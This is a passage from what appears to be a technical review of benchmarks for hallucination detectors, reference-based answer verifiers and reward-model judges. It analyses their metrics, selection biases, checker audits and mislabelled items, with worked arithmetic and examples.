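| FaithBench | A summary | Two or three people, mostly specialists | About 53%, plus disputed cases | Balanced accuracy | 50% |

Plain accuracy is misleading on HaluEval's general part, because a judge that never flags anything scores about 80% and one that always flags scores about 20%. ChatGPT scored 79.4%, slightly below the judge that never flags. Two older OpenAI models scored 80.4%, almost exactly matching that judge, and Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon scored 19% to 20%, no better than always flagging. On the generated part, where giving the same answer every time doesn't help, ChatGPT scored 62.6% on questions, 72.4% on dialogue and 58.5% on summaries.

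*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 natural responses from six models, in which people marked the unsupported words. In one example, the source gives 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for a 3D ultrasound, and 24 to 30 weeks as the time for the best pictures. The response instead gives 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures.

The metric, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of flagged responses that are faulty, with recall $Q$, the share of faulty responses that the detector flags:

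$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

A detector that flags every response has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of responses that contain errors. That share is 43.1% across all of RAGTruth, which gives an F1 of 60%. It is probably lower in the test set, where GPT-3.5 had a precision of only 37.1%. Random flagging would have a precision equal to the share of faulty responses, so if GPT-3.5 did at least that well, at most 37.1% of test responses contain errors. Flagging all of them would then give an F1 of 54% or less.

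GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.4%. It caught 97.9% of the faulty responses, but more than half of the responses it flagged were not faulty. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the rest of RAGTruth scored 78.7%. Part of its advantage may come from learning the annotators' conventions. For example, if the source doesn't mention credit cards, they count the claim that a restaurant takes them as an error, even if the claim is true.

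LLM-AggreFact, which accompanies *MiniCheck*, combines ten datasets of sentences with human labels for whether a document supports them. It gives contradicted and merely unsupported sentences the same label. A MiniCheck model with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4 on this benchmark at 1/400 of the cost.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound items that a detector accepts and the share of faulty items that it flags, so a detector that always gives the same answer scores 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025) uses it to compare detectors on four sets of summaries. Two of these sets, AggreFact and TofuEval, are also part of LLM-AggreFact.

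| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| HHEM-2.1, 110 million parameters | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |

On average, o3-mini was no better than GPT-4o, although it was far better on JudgeBench. Comparing a summary with its source may depend more on careful reading than on long chains of reasoning. Splitting summaries into separate claims helped some of the small detectors but not the large models.

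FaithBench has much lower scores because of how Bao and colleagues chose its items. They kept articles for which five existing detectors often disagreed about the summaries. When two detectors disagree on an item, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such items must be 50%. The selection therefore partly explains why the best detectors were reported to score near 50%. MiniCheck was not used in the selection, so its score of only about 55% in the original test is more informative.

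Bao and colleagues also separate harmful additions from "benign" ones, which are absent from the source but true or reasonable. This distinction affects how language models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when only clearly unwanted content counted against it, and joint seventh when benign and questionable additions counted too.

### Marking the exact words

Newer suites often test whether models can locate an error as well as detect it, and *SHAM-Bench* (2026) does this across several tasks. Locating an error is much harder than judging a whole response. On RAGTruth, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 fell from 63.4% to 28.3% when it had to mark the unsupported words, and the trained Llama 2 model's fell from 78.7% to 52.7%.

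People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator of the Mu-SHROOM dataset with the majority of the others. The average F1 was 65% when they counted characters and 29% when they required identical boundaries. A detector that scores in the 50s by characters may therefore be closer to human performance than it looks, although the datasets differ. Belikova and Rykov also show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked characters, words, names or sentences.

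Belikova and Rykov's own metric gives full credit for any marked span that lies inside the annotated error. This avoids penalizing a detector for being more precise than the annotators, but a detector can also get a perfect score by marking a single character inside each error. They therefore recommend using the metric alongside measures of overlap.

Other suites average over claims. The AI judge in *HalluScan* (2026) scores a response by the share of its claims that are supported. A response with 19 supported claims and one invented court case would score 95% but fail both of Valjakka and colleagues' tests.

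### Which errors detectors miss

In HaluEval's summarization task, ChatGPT most often missed details that were factually correct but didn't fit the document. These accounted for 3,106 of the 3,868 faulty summaries it accepted. ChatGPT seems to have checked the details against information from its training instead of the document. In the question-answering task, half of the 3,109 misses were answers based on a misunderstanding of the question. These are counts, not rates, so an error type may be the most common partly because the test contains more examples of it.

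On RAGTruth, every detector compared on subtle and evident errors missed the subtle ones more often. An evident error might be a wrong number or a misspelled name, while a subtle one might swap in a word with different implications or add an inference that the source doesn't quite justify. People find subtle errors hard too. In FaithBench's first round, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance, and it rose considerably only after they discussed their disagreements.

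### What evidence adds

Li and colleagues tested the effect of retrieval by giving ChatGPT relevant facts from Wikipedia before it judged a response. They also tried asking it to reason step by step.

| HaluEval part | ChatGPT alone | With retrieved facts | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 62.6 | 76.8 | 59.6 |
| Dialogue | 72.4 | 73.8 | 71.4 |
| Summaries | 58.5 | | 61.2 |
| General requests | 86.2 | 90.7 | 86.5 |

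(The 86.2% for general requests conflicts with the 79.4% that Li and colleagues report elsewhere for the same model and task, so the gain there is less certain.)

Giving ChatGPT retrieved facts raised its score on questions by 14 points, while having it reason lowered the score by 3. This supports the idea that judges of factual claims are limited more by missing knowledge than by too little time to think. However, the test favoured retrieval because the questions came from a dataset built on Wikipedia, which was sure to contain the answers. Current models also know more than the 2023 ChatGPT model tested, so retrieval probably helps them mainly with obscure or recent facts.

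Showing a judge human annotations of other summaries of the same document can help even more than showing it the document alone. Tamber and colleagues gave judges nine other summaries of each article, with human-marked errors. o3-mini then reached 84.0% on FaithBench, against 68.8% for the best result without the annotations. It flagged 81% of the clearly faulty summaries and 13% of the sound ones. The method suits a leaderboard that reuses the same articles for every new model, but it can't help with a document whose summaries nobody has annotated.

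Evidence can also make a judge less accurate if the judge treats it as complete. GPT-5.4 did this when it flagged 381 of 499 correct answers, most of them probably for details that the short reference didn't mention. When Valjakka and colleagues removed such details from a set of answers, the false alarm rate under the support prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Rewriting the prompt is easier than editing the answers. In their tests with GPT-5-mini, stating the right criterion improved agreement with the human labels, but adding more detailed instructions on how to apply it made no detectable difference.

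## Verifiers that compare an answer with a reference

A judge that has the correct answer doesn't need to solve the problem. If the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20 and the reference answer is 77, the judge only has to check whether the response gives 77. This removes the main reason strong models failed on JudgeBench. The judge still has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. "Seventy-seven", "77.0" and "7 × 11" all match the reference, while "about 80" might or might not, depending on the question.

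Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the task as two steps:

$$E(q, r, a) = \psi(\varepsilon(q, r),\, a)$$

For a question $q$ and a response $r$, the function $\varepsilon$ finds the final answer, and $\psi$ returns 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference $a$ and 0 if it isn't. Both steps can go wrong. A reasoning model may produce several intermediate results and revise its answer along the way, so the final answer can be hard to find.

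Equivalence also depends on what the question asks for. The expressions $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$ are equal, but only the second is right if the task is to expand the first. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30 patterns of this kind from annotators' explanations. For example, if the reference lists several possible answers, a response needs to give only one, unless the question asks for all of them.

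### Rules, prompted models and trained verifiers

A rule-based checker extracts the answer by pattern matching, standardizes the notation, and compares the result with the reference as text, a number or algebra. A widely used example is math-verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face. Such programs need little compute, but they handle only the answer formats their developers anticipated. Xin (2026) found in *Where the Verifier Fails* that math-verify rejects a correct fraction if a full stop follows it. Chen and colleagues note that rule-based tools also have trouble matching "one hundred" with "100".

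A general language model can easily match those two, given a suitable prompt. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to compare only the final results, trust the reference, and ignore differences in form. The comparison can still fail. In one of the paper's examples, Zoe picks five apples, six remain on the tree, and the question asks for the difference. The reference is 1, but the response subtracts six from five and gets −1. The open model gpt-oss rejected the response because the signs differ, while the human annotators accepted it. The annotators' reading seems sensible, since the question doesn't say which number to subtract from which.

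Trained verifiers are usually small language models fine-tuned for this one task. To train xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 models to questions from 24 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each training response twice, and people checked the harder mathematics and the cases where the two labels differed. The team then varied the answers, for example by replacing option letters with Roman numerals and rephrasing "The answer is B" in many ways. The smallest xVerify, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 96.9% on their test set, about the same as GPT-4o. The test responses came from the same pool as the training data, which gives xVerify an advantage.

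CompassVerifier puts more emphasis on formulas. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote reference answers in up to three equivalent forms, and an algebra program checked them. Adding these examples raised the 7B model's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%. Also adding examples based on known verifier mistakes raised it to 87.5%.

Long sequences are hard for trained verifiers to check because one missing element makes the whole answer wrong. In one of Yan and colleagues' items, the task is to sort 19 words alphabetically. The response lists 17 words in the correct order but leaves out "cortex" and "foot". A verifier that checks the order but not the count will accept this response.

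### Two kinds of error

A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. The rates are

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}, \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

If a share $s$ of the answers is right, then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-s)(1-\text{FPR})$$

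A verifier can therefore have a different accuracy on every benchmark, even if its error rates never change. Gupta and Joshi cite rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The rule checker's accuracy would be 20 points higher (95% to 75%) if half of the answers were right, but only 9 points higher if 90% were right.

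### VerifyBench

Yan and colleagues released VerifyBench in May 2025 and revised it in 2026. The scores below come from the revised version. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, 250 for each of four answer types: numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple choice and short text. Each question has one right and one wrong response, and the verifier judges each response separately. A verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 50%, and one that guesses at random scores 50% on average.

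The questions come from 41 sources in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, and exclude proofs and open-ended tasks. Yan and colleagues had 22 models answer 8,000 candidate questions and used Llama 3.3 70B to give each response a provisional label. At least two people then checked each item considered for the benchmark, and a more experienced annotator settled disagreements. The annotators could see the provisional labels, which may have influenced their judgments. They evidently didn't just copy the labels, because Llama 3.3 70B later scored only 83.3% against the final ones.

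Most strong models did well. GPT-4o scored 93.2%, and the best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 95.9%. The rule-based math-verify scored 85.6% on numbers and 75.6% on expressions, but only 55.0% on multiple choice and 51.6% on text, barely better than rejecting every answer. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that math-verify does reject nearly every answer outside mathematics. On their classification questions, its F1 score was zero, meaning it accepted no correct answers.

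The models' mistakes were concentrated in a few types of answer. GPT-4o scored 87.1% on answers with several unordered values and 78.1% on equations. According to Yan and colleagues, models often reject a list because its values are in a different order from the reference, or an expression because it isn't simplified.

### VerifyBench-Hard and the verifier that rejects everything

To build a harder test, Yan and colleagues collected about 1.45 million responses from 18 open models and had five strong models judge them. They sampled from the responses on which the judges split three to two, and had people label the sample without seeing any provisional labels. After they removed unsuitable items, 1,000 responses remained, 291 right and 709 wrong.

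A verifier that rejects everything therefore scores 70.9%. These are some of the published scores, in per cent:

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything (imaginary) | 50.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| math-verify | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| xVerify-8B | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.2 | 86.6 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6 | 87.9 |
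| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 |

GPT-4o scored 1.7 points higher than it would have by rejecting every answer, but the margin of error is almost 3 points. Of the 21 prompted models tested, 12 scored lower than they would have by rejecting every answer.

The comparison is unfair to Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-32B and the three other models whose verdicts were used to select the items. When five verdicts split three to two, at most three can be right, so the models' average accuracy on the verdicts used for selection can't exceed 60%. Their published scores average 60.6%, so at least some of the verdicts behind those scores must come from a new run, but the selection still lowers the scores a lot. Verdicts from GPT-4o and gpt-oss weren't used to select items.

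Math-verify has the opposite advantage, because the items are ones that language models found hard, and these aren't necessarily hard for a rule-based verifier. On numeric answers it scored 84.5%, slightly more than gpt-oss-120b.

### Why balanced accuracy is needed

Balanced accuracy weights right and wrong answers equally, so a verifier that rejects everything scores only 50%. Yan and colleagues don't report it, and plain accuracy is consistent with a wide range of values. GPT-4o, for example, made 274 errors on VerifyBench-Hard. Its balanced accuracy would be 53% if every error was a rejected right answer, meaning it accepted only 17 of the 291 right answers, and 81% if every error was an accepted wrong answer.

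The uncertainty is large enough to reverse rankings. Rule checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. If all 240 of math-verify's errors were of this kind, its balanced accuracy would be 59%. If GPT-4o's errors were split evenly between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, its balanced accuracy would be 67%, higher than math-verify's even though GPT-4o's overall accuracy is lower.

Liu and colleagues, who built CompassVerifier, tested several verifiers on the same hard set and published F1 scores as well. With $e$ errors in total and an F1 score of $F$, the number of right answers accepted is

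$$\frac{eF}{2(1-F)}$$

CompassVerifier-32B made 103 errors per 1,000 items and had an F1 of 81.1%, which implies that it accepted about 221 right answers and rejected about 70. The other 33 or so errors were wrong answers that it accepted. The other estimates in this table come from the same calculation. It assumes that F1 refers to right answers and that the set had the same mix of right and wrong answers when Liu and colleagues used it.

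| Verifier | Accuracy | FNR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 89.7 | 24 | 5 | 86 |
| xVerify-8B | 83.2 | 30 | 11 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.8 | 49 | 6 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.5 | 40 | 14 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 61 | 24 | 58 |

DeepSeek-V3 was 3 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-72B, but the two had the same balanced accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 rejected more answers, which raises accuracy on a set with so many wrong ones. Even the best verifier here rejected about a quarter of the right answers.

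These estimates seem to conflict with Yan and colleagues' observation that larger models tend to accept wrong answers, but the prompt may explain the difference. When Liu and colleagues used Yan and colleagues' prompt instead, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 78.5% to about 63%. By the same calculation, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 14% to about 36%. A prompted model's instructions therefore partly determine whether it is too strict or too lenient.

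Some of the counted errors are also doubtful. In one VerifyBench item, the task is to find the possible eccentricities of a hyperbola. The response gives every value from $\sqrt{(3+\sqrt5)/2}$ upwards. The judge, gpt-oss, found that this bound equals $(1+\sqrt5)/2$, the correct lower bound, and accepted the response. The annotators had labelled the response incorrect, so the judge's verdict counted as an error even though it looks correct.

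### Taking the reference away

Yan and colleagues also tested twelve models on VerifyBench without the reference answers. Eleven lost 5.6 to 19.0 points. The score of Llama 3.2 1B, which was already below 50%, didn't change noticeably.

Without the reference, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, a fivefold increase in errors. This fits the explanation of JudgeBench's difficulty and shows how much of a verifier's apparent skill comes from having the reference.

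The loss in points understates how much weak models depend on the reference, because their scores start closer to chance. Llama 3.2 3B lost only 5.6 points, but that was half of its margin above chance. Qwen3-1.7B lost 61% of its margin and Qwen3-32B lost 37%, presumably because stronger models can solve more of the questions without the reference.

Conventional reward models, which don't take a reference, also made many errors on these questions. Yan and colleagues gave six of them a pair of responses to each question, one right and one wrong, and the models chose the right one 62% to 78% of the time. One model scored 93.3% on the first RewardBench but 63.5% here. The two specialised reward models did best.

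### The other VerifyBench, and VerifierBench

In July 2025, another group (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) released a different benchmark also called *VerifyBench*. It has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, taken from university courses and academic competitions. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote all the responses, which average 4,553 tokens. The verifier receives either the whole response or only the final answer, and in some tests it can write at most eight tokens.

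That limit rules out verifiers that reason before they answer. The Qwen3 models and the models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 produced no valid verdicts under it. Among the models that did, trained verifiers erred mostly by rejecting right answers, and general models by accepting wrong ones. On full responses in mathematics, xVerify-9B accepted 54% of the right answers and had an accuracy of 83.0%. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 92% of the right answers but had an accuracy of only 78.2%, so it must have accepted many more wrong answers than xVerify-9B did.

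The trained verifiers were much better at recognising correct answers in chemistry than in mathematics, and xVerify-9B accepted 94% of the correct chemistry answers. This may be because mathematical answers come in more equivalent forms. Chemistry requires some background knowledge, such as that NaCl and sodium chloride are the same, but a trained model can learn many such pairs.

Like VerifyBench-Hard, VerifierBench selects for disagreement. Liu and colleagues released it with CompassVerifier in August 2025. They started with more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models and discarded those on which three Qwen models agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest several times with different prompts, and people labelled the cases where its verdicts still varied. Most of these were wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues removed some of the wrong ones to balance the set.

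Of the 2,817 resulting items, 1,092 are correct, 1,526 are incorrect and 199 are invalid. The invalid label covers broken questions as well as responses that stop midway, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer. Invalid items count as incorrect in the main scores.

| Suite | Made by | Items | Rejecting everything scores | GPT-4o | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | Yan and colleagues | 2,000 | 50.0 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
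| VerifyBench-Hard | Yan and colleagues | 1,000 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 87.9 |
| VerifyBench (science and mathematics) | Li and colleagues | 3,989 | 55 | | 91.0 |
| VerifierBench | Liu and colleagues | 2,817 | 61.2 | 76.4 | 90.8 |

(The 91.0% is for full responses with the eight-token limit. VerifierBench's scores average four fields equally, so its reject-everything line is approximate.)

CompassVerifier-32B has the best VerifierBench score, with the advantage of training data from the same pipeline as the benchmark. It led xVerify-8B by 10 points on VerifierBench but by only 5 on VerifyBench-Hard, and it scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on the ordinary VerifyBench. These scores predate the best models of late 2026, which might do considerably better.

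VerifierBench's results by answer type show that accuracy can be misleading. On sequences, GPT-4o scored 86.8% on accuracy but 35.4% on F1, because most of the sequences were wrong and it rejected many of the correct ones. On formulas, it scored 67.2% on accuracy and 11.0% on F1, which means it accepted about seven correct formulas. CompassVerifier-32B accepted about 86 correct formulas, so GPT-4o rejected more than nine in ten of them. Liu and colleagues asked for a verdict without written reasoning, which probably hurt most where matching two expressions takes algebra.

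The suites also differ in what counts as a match. Yan and colleagues prompt the judge to ignore units, while Li and colleagues' annotators consider them. A verifier that follows one suite's convention perfectly can lose points on another.

### Audits of checkers in use

Gupta and Joshi report that Huang and colleagues tested rule-based checkers in different fields. In mathematics, almost every answer the checkers accepted was right (a precision of at least 0.99), and their recall, the share of right answers they accepted, averaged 0.86 to 0.93. In general science, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58. Science answers often include words, units or chemical names, which are harder to cover with rules.

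They also cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were right. This differs from the false negative rate, which is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, 38.5% implies a false negative rate of 63% when half of all responses are right, but only 16% when 80% are right.

Model verifiers can fail in the other direction, and some even accept responses that contain no answer at all.

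Xin's audit in September 2026 tested checkers without anyone having to label responses. It rewrote 4,990 known answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction differently, so any rejection of a rewritten answer is a false negative. It also made changes that turn a correct answer into a wrong one, such as adding 1 to a number, to test for false positives.

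| Checker | Accepted, forms it claims to handle | Accepted, all forms |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison, from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2 | 87 |
| Text, then number, then algebra | 87.3 | 87 |
| math-verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9 | 80 |
| math-verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8 | 42 |

Each checker's score covers only the answer forms in its stated scope, although Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a comparison on identical inputs. The text comparison's scope, for example, excludes sets and unreduced fractions such as 2/4, so its rejections of these don't count. The last column adds the excluded forms back, using Xin's rejection rates for them. The text comparison then no longer has the highest score, but the range is still wide.

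Most of the failures had trivial causes. In math-verify's LaTeX setting, 93% of failures came from spaces, line breaks and punctuation. The two math-verify settings gave different verdicts on half of the rewrites.

The checker in the second row returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers, but it never rejected one that it could read. It was also the only checker reported to accept off-by-one answers in the audit. It accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. A tolerance of 0.01% is reasonable for a measured length, but not for a count, such as the number of ways to arrange some books.

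Xin points out that real responses don't contain these rewrites in equal proportions, so the percentages aren't error rates for any model's answers. A model that always ended its answers with a full stop would score much lower under math-verify than one that never did, even if both solved the same problems. Xin therefore recommends that papers name the checker, its version and its settings whenever they report an accuracy.

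## Wrong labels, leaked questions and other limits on what a score means

Many benchmarks take their labels from automatic checkers. A checker's mistake can mislabel a pair of responses, and a judge that picks the better one then loses a point.

### The arithmetic of wrong labels

Suppose a share $e$ of the pairs in a benchmark have their labels the wrong way round. A judge picks the better response with probability $a$, whether or not the label is right. It earns a point when it and the label are both right, or both wrong:

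$$\text{score} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%, so its error rate looks almost twice as high as it is. A perfect judge scores 95%, and one that guesses at random still scores 50%, so wrong labels lower the scores of the most accurate judges most.

In some pairs, neither response is better. Any judge gets about half of these right, so if they make up 10% of a benchmark, a perfect judge loses about 5 points.

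The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of errors in the benchmark's labels. This assumption can fail when language models supply the labels, as in RewardBench 2's factuality domain. A judge that shares the models' mistakes earns points for making them and can outscore a perfect judge.

### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong labels

Keeping only the pairs that a judge appears to get wrong can raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled and the judge is 90% accurate. It picks the worse response in 98 of the 980 correctly labelled pairs. It also picks the better response in 18 of the mislabelled pairs, which counts as an error. The filtered set has 116 pairs, and 16% of them are mislabelled, up from 2%. Filtering again with a second judge that is equally accurate and errs independently would leave about 10 correctly labelled pairs and 16 mislabelled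 ones. Real judges share errors, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured label errors in ImageNet, a standard image recognition test whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, but among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% are mislabelled. Only 11% of these 1,892 images were correctly labelled pictures of one object, which is what a benchmark builder would want.

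Guo relates the share of wrong labels after filtering, $\theta$, to the share before, $\pi$:

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

$f$ is the share of all images that survive the filter, and $c$ is the share of mislabelled images that survive it. With $f$ at 3.8%, these results imply that about 21% of mislabelled images survived, compared with less than 2% of correctly labelled ones.

Checking by hand after the filter seems to help. The images in ImageNet-A went through a similar filter, and people then selected the clear ones. An annotator working for Guo found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample of these images, no higher than the rate in ImageNet as a whole.

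JudgeBench's filter differs in requiring at least one response that matches the answer key. If the key is wrong and GPT-4o always gives the true answer, no response matches and the filter removes the question. A question with a wrong key stays in only if GPT-4o's answers vary and at least one matches that key.

### An audit using item response theory

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Sander Land and Daniel Bikel, 2026) looks for wrong labels. It uses results from 114 models, six of them reward models, on 20,986 items from JudgeBench, RM-Bench, both RewardBenches and three sets of multiple-choice questions. The audit doesn't cover the verifier suites or the benchmarks for unsupported claims.

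Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. The version Land and Bikel use gives the probability that model $m$ agrees with the label on item $i$ as

$$P = c_i + \frac{d_i - c_i}{1 + \exp(-k_i(\theta_m - b_i))}$$

Here, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $k_i$ is how sharply the result depends on ability. The probability of agreeing with the label is $c_i$ for very weak models and $d_i$ for very strong ones.

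For a correctly labelled item, $d_i$ should be close to 1, but if the label is wrong, stronger models should agree with it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice, once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$, and flag it if the second curve predicts the models' answers better. For example, if $c_i$ is 0.5, $k_i$ is 1 and $b_i$ is 0, a strong model with ability 2 would agree with the label 94% of the time under the first curve and 6% under the second. A weak model with ability −2 would agree 56% of the time under the first and 44% under the second, so whether the item is flagged depends mostly on the strong models' answers.

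Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from the 16,300 items on which better models clearly tended to do better, to keep bad labels from distorting the estimates. They then held those estimates fixed while fitting each item.

This flagged 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. To check the flags, GPT-5.4 reviewed each item with arguments from strong models on both sides and classified its label as correct, wrong or a matter of taste. It found that 95% of the 200 strongest flags were wrong labels, not counting matters of taste. It classified 81% of all 874 flagged items as either wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. That 3% is roughly 550 items, so the method may miss more than 40% of the items with either fault. Land and Bikel also read every strongly flagged item except those in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

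Strong models can agree on a wrong answer. Experts wrote and checked the GPQA questions, so Land and Bikel assumed that the labels were right, but the method still flagged 6 of 165 questions, or 4%. In these cases, weak models seem to guess while strong ones agree on a plausible wrong option. A flagged item is therefore worth checking again, but a flag rate of 4% or 5% on a hard test may be only weak evidence of wrong labels. GPT-5.4 could also share the strong models' mistakes. Removing it from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspect items, but that doesn't rule out errors that all the strong models share.

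### What the audit found

These are the flag rates outside RM-Bench. The counts leave out items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, most of which were easy.

| Benchmark | Part | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Knowledge | 97 | 14% |
| | Mathematics | 41 | 7% |
| | Reasoning | 66 | 5% |
| | Coding | 37 | 3% |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise instructions | 112 | 21% |
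| | Focus | 406 | 10% |
| | Factuality | 380 | 10% |
| | Mathematics | 147 | 9% |
| | Safety | 328 | 7% |
| First RewardBench | Chat | 196 | 13% |
| | Chat Hard | 412 | 10% |
| | Safety | 398 | 4% |
| | Reasoning | 1,120 | under 1% |

In the Chat Hard part of the first RewardBench, the rate of Land and Bikel's strong flags differed by the source of the labels. In the 45 pairs from MT-Bench, the chosen response is the one GPT-4 scored higher, and 8 of the pairs (18%) got strong flags. In one of these, about business etiquette in Japan, the chosen response says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, which reverses the usual norm. The rejected response is shorter and accurate. In the groups of pairs from LLMBar, the rate was only 4% to 7% even though LLMBar used a filter against ChatGPT, perhaps because the pairs were also checked by hand.

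### Answer keys and final answers

Tan and colleagues checked each response against the answer key in two ways, so neither check can reveal that the key is wrong.

One JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along the curve $y = 180 - x^2/45$ before it lands. The prey lands at $x = 90$, so the distance is

$$\int_0^{90}\sqrt{1+\frac{4x^2}{2025}}\,dx \approx 209.1$$

The answer key lists 198.7, an error that, according to Land and Bikel, arose when MMLU-Pro's builders turned the original problem into a question with ten options. The chosen response gives 198.7 and the rejected one gives 202.7. Both set up the correct integral and then guess its value, so a judge that solves the problem has no reason to prefer either.

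Adding answer options can also spoil a sound question. For a question about how viruses most commonly kill cells, the answer key lists triggering the cell's self-destruction. MMLU-Pro added the option that the cell bursts as the virus multiplies, which is about as defensible. JudgeBench pairs a response that gives one of these answers with a response that gives the other.

JudgeBench doesn't separately check for right answers reached by bad arguments, and in some pairs both responses give the same answer. In one mathematics pair, both responses find the correct sum, 14, but neither repeats the option's letter five times as instructed. One omits the letter and the other writes it eight times.

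### Code that passes its tests

A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs, so it can miss a bug that shows up only on others. One task in the first RewardBench is to average the integers from $n$ to $m$ and round to the nearest whole number. The chosen program, written in Rust, computes `(m + n) / 2` with integer division, which drops the remainder, so for 1 and 2 it returns 1 instead of 2. The rejected program adds 1 before dividing and correctly returns 2.

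Tests can also fail good code. In one JudgeBench pair, the rejected program uses a library that wasn't installed on the machine that ran the tests. The chosen program ran, but it is so slow that it would probably exceed the contest's time limit. In an RM-Bench pair, the chosen and rejected programs contain an identical function, and only the explanation and an added example differ.

Liu and colleagues relied on unit tests to label RM-Bench's code, and Tan and colleagues did no extra filtering of their coding pairs. The audit flagged 10% to 12% of RM-Bench's code comparisons, but under 1% of the comparisons in the first RewardBench's Reasoning part, which takes its code from the same collection of problems. The rejected program there has a known bug, so the label doesn't depend entirely on the tests.

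### Majority votes and programs that check instructions

A majority vote among models works well if their wrong answers differ. Suppose five models each have a 40% chance of solving a problem. If their wrong answers differ, two right answers may be enough to win the vote. If every model that fails gives the same wrong answer, that answer wins 68% of the time.

Malik and colleagues checked their majority-vote answers in RewardBench 2's mathematics by hand, but at least one error seems to have got through. The task is to solve $t + c = -\frac{1}{C}\ln|cv + 9.806|$ for $v$, and the chosen response confuses $c$ with $C$. A rejected response keeps them apart and gets

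$$v = \frac{e^{-C(t+c)} - 9.806}{c}$$

None of the generative models in the audit agreed with the label.

Precise instruction following had the highest flag rate of any part outside RM-Bench. Some of its constraints are harder for a program to check than they look. One prompt asks for at least ten palindromes of five letters or more. Land and Bikel counted seven in the chosen response and eight in a rejected one, so neither complies. GPT-5.4 had upheld this label, apparently because it relied on other models' miscounts.

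### RM-Bench's shortened answers

These are RM-Bench's flag rates:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15% | 13% | 32% |
| Code | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Mathematics | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Safety | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The three columns use the same underlying pairs, so mistakes in the original labels can't explain why hard chat stands out. The likely cause is the concise style, which makes the correct chat answers about a ninth as long as the detailed ones. When a user asks how to make escargot, the concise chosen response is a one-sentence summary, while the detailed rejected one is a full recipe with quantities and cooking times. The recipe might still be the better answer even with a small error.

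Shortening the responses can also remove the planted error. For a request to write the Timsort algorithm in the language Lean 4, the concise chosen response describes a "merge sort-like approach" and the concise rejected one describes a "divide-and-conquer approach". Merge sort is a divide-and-conquer method, so a judge has little basis for preferring either response.

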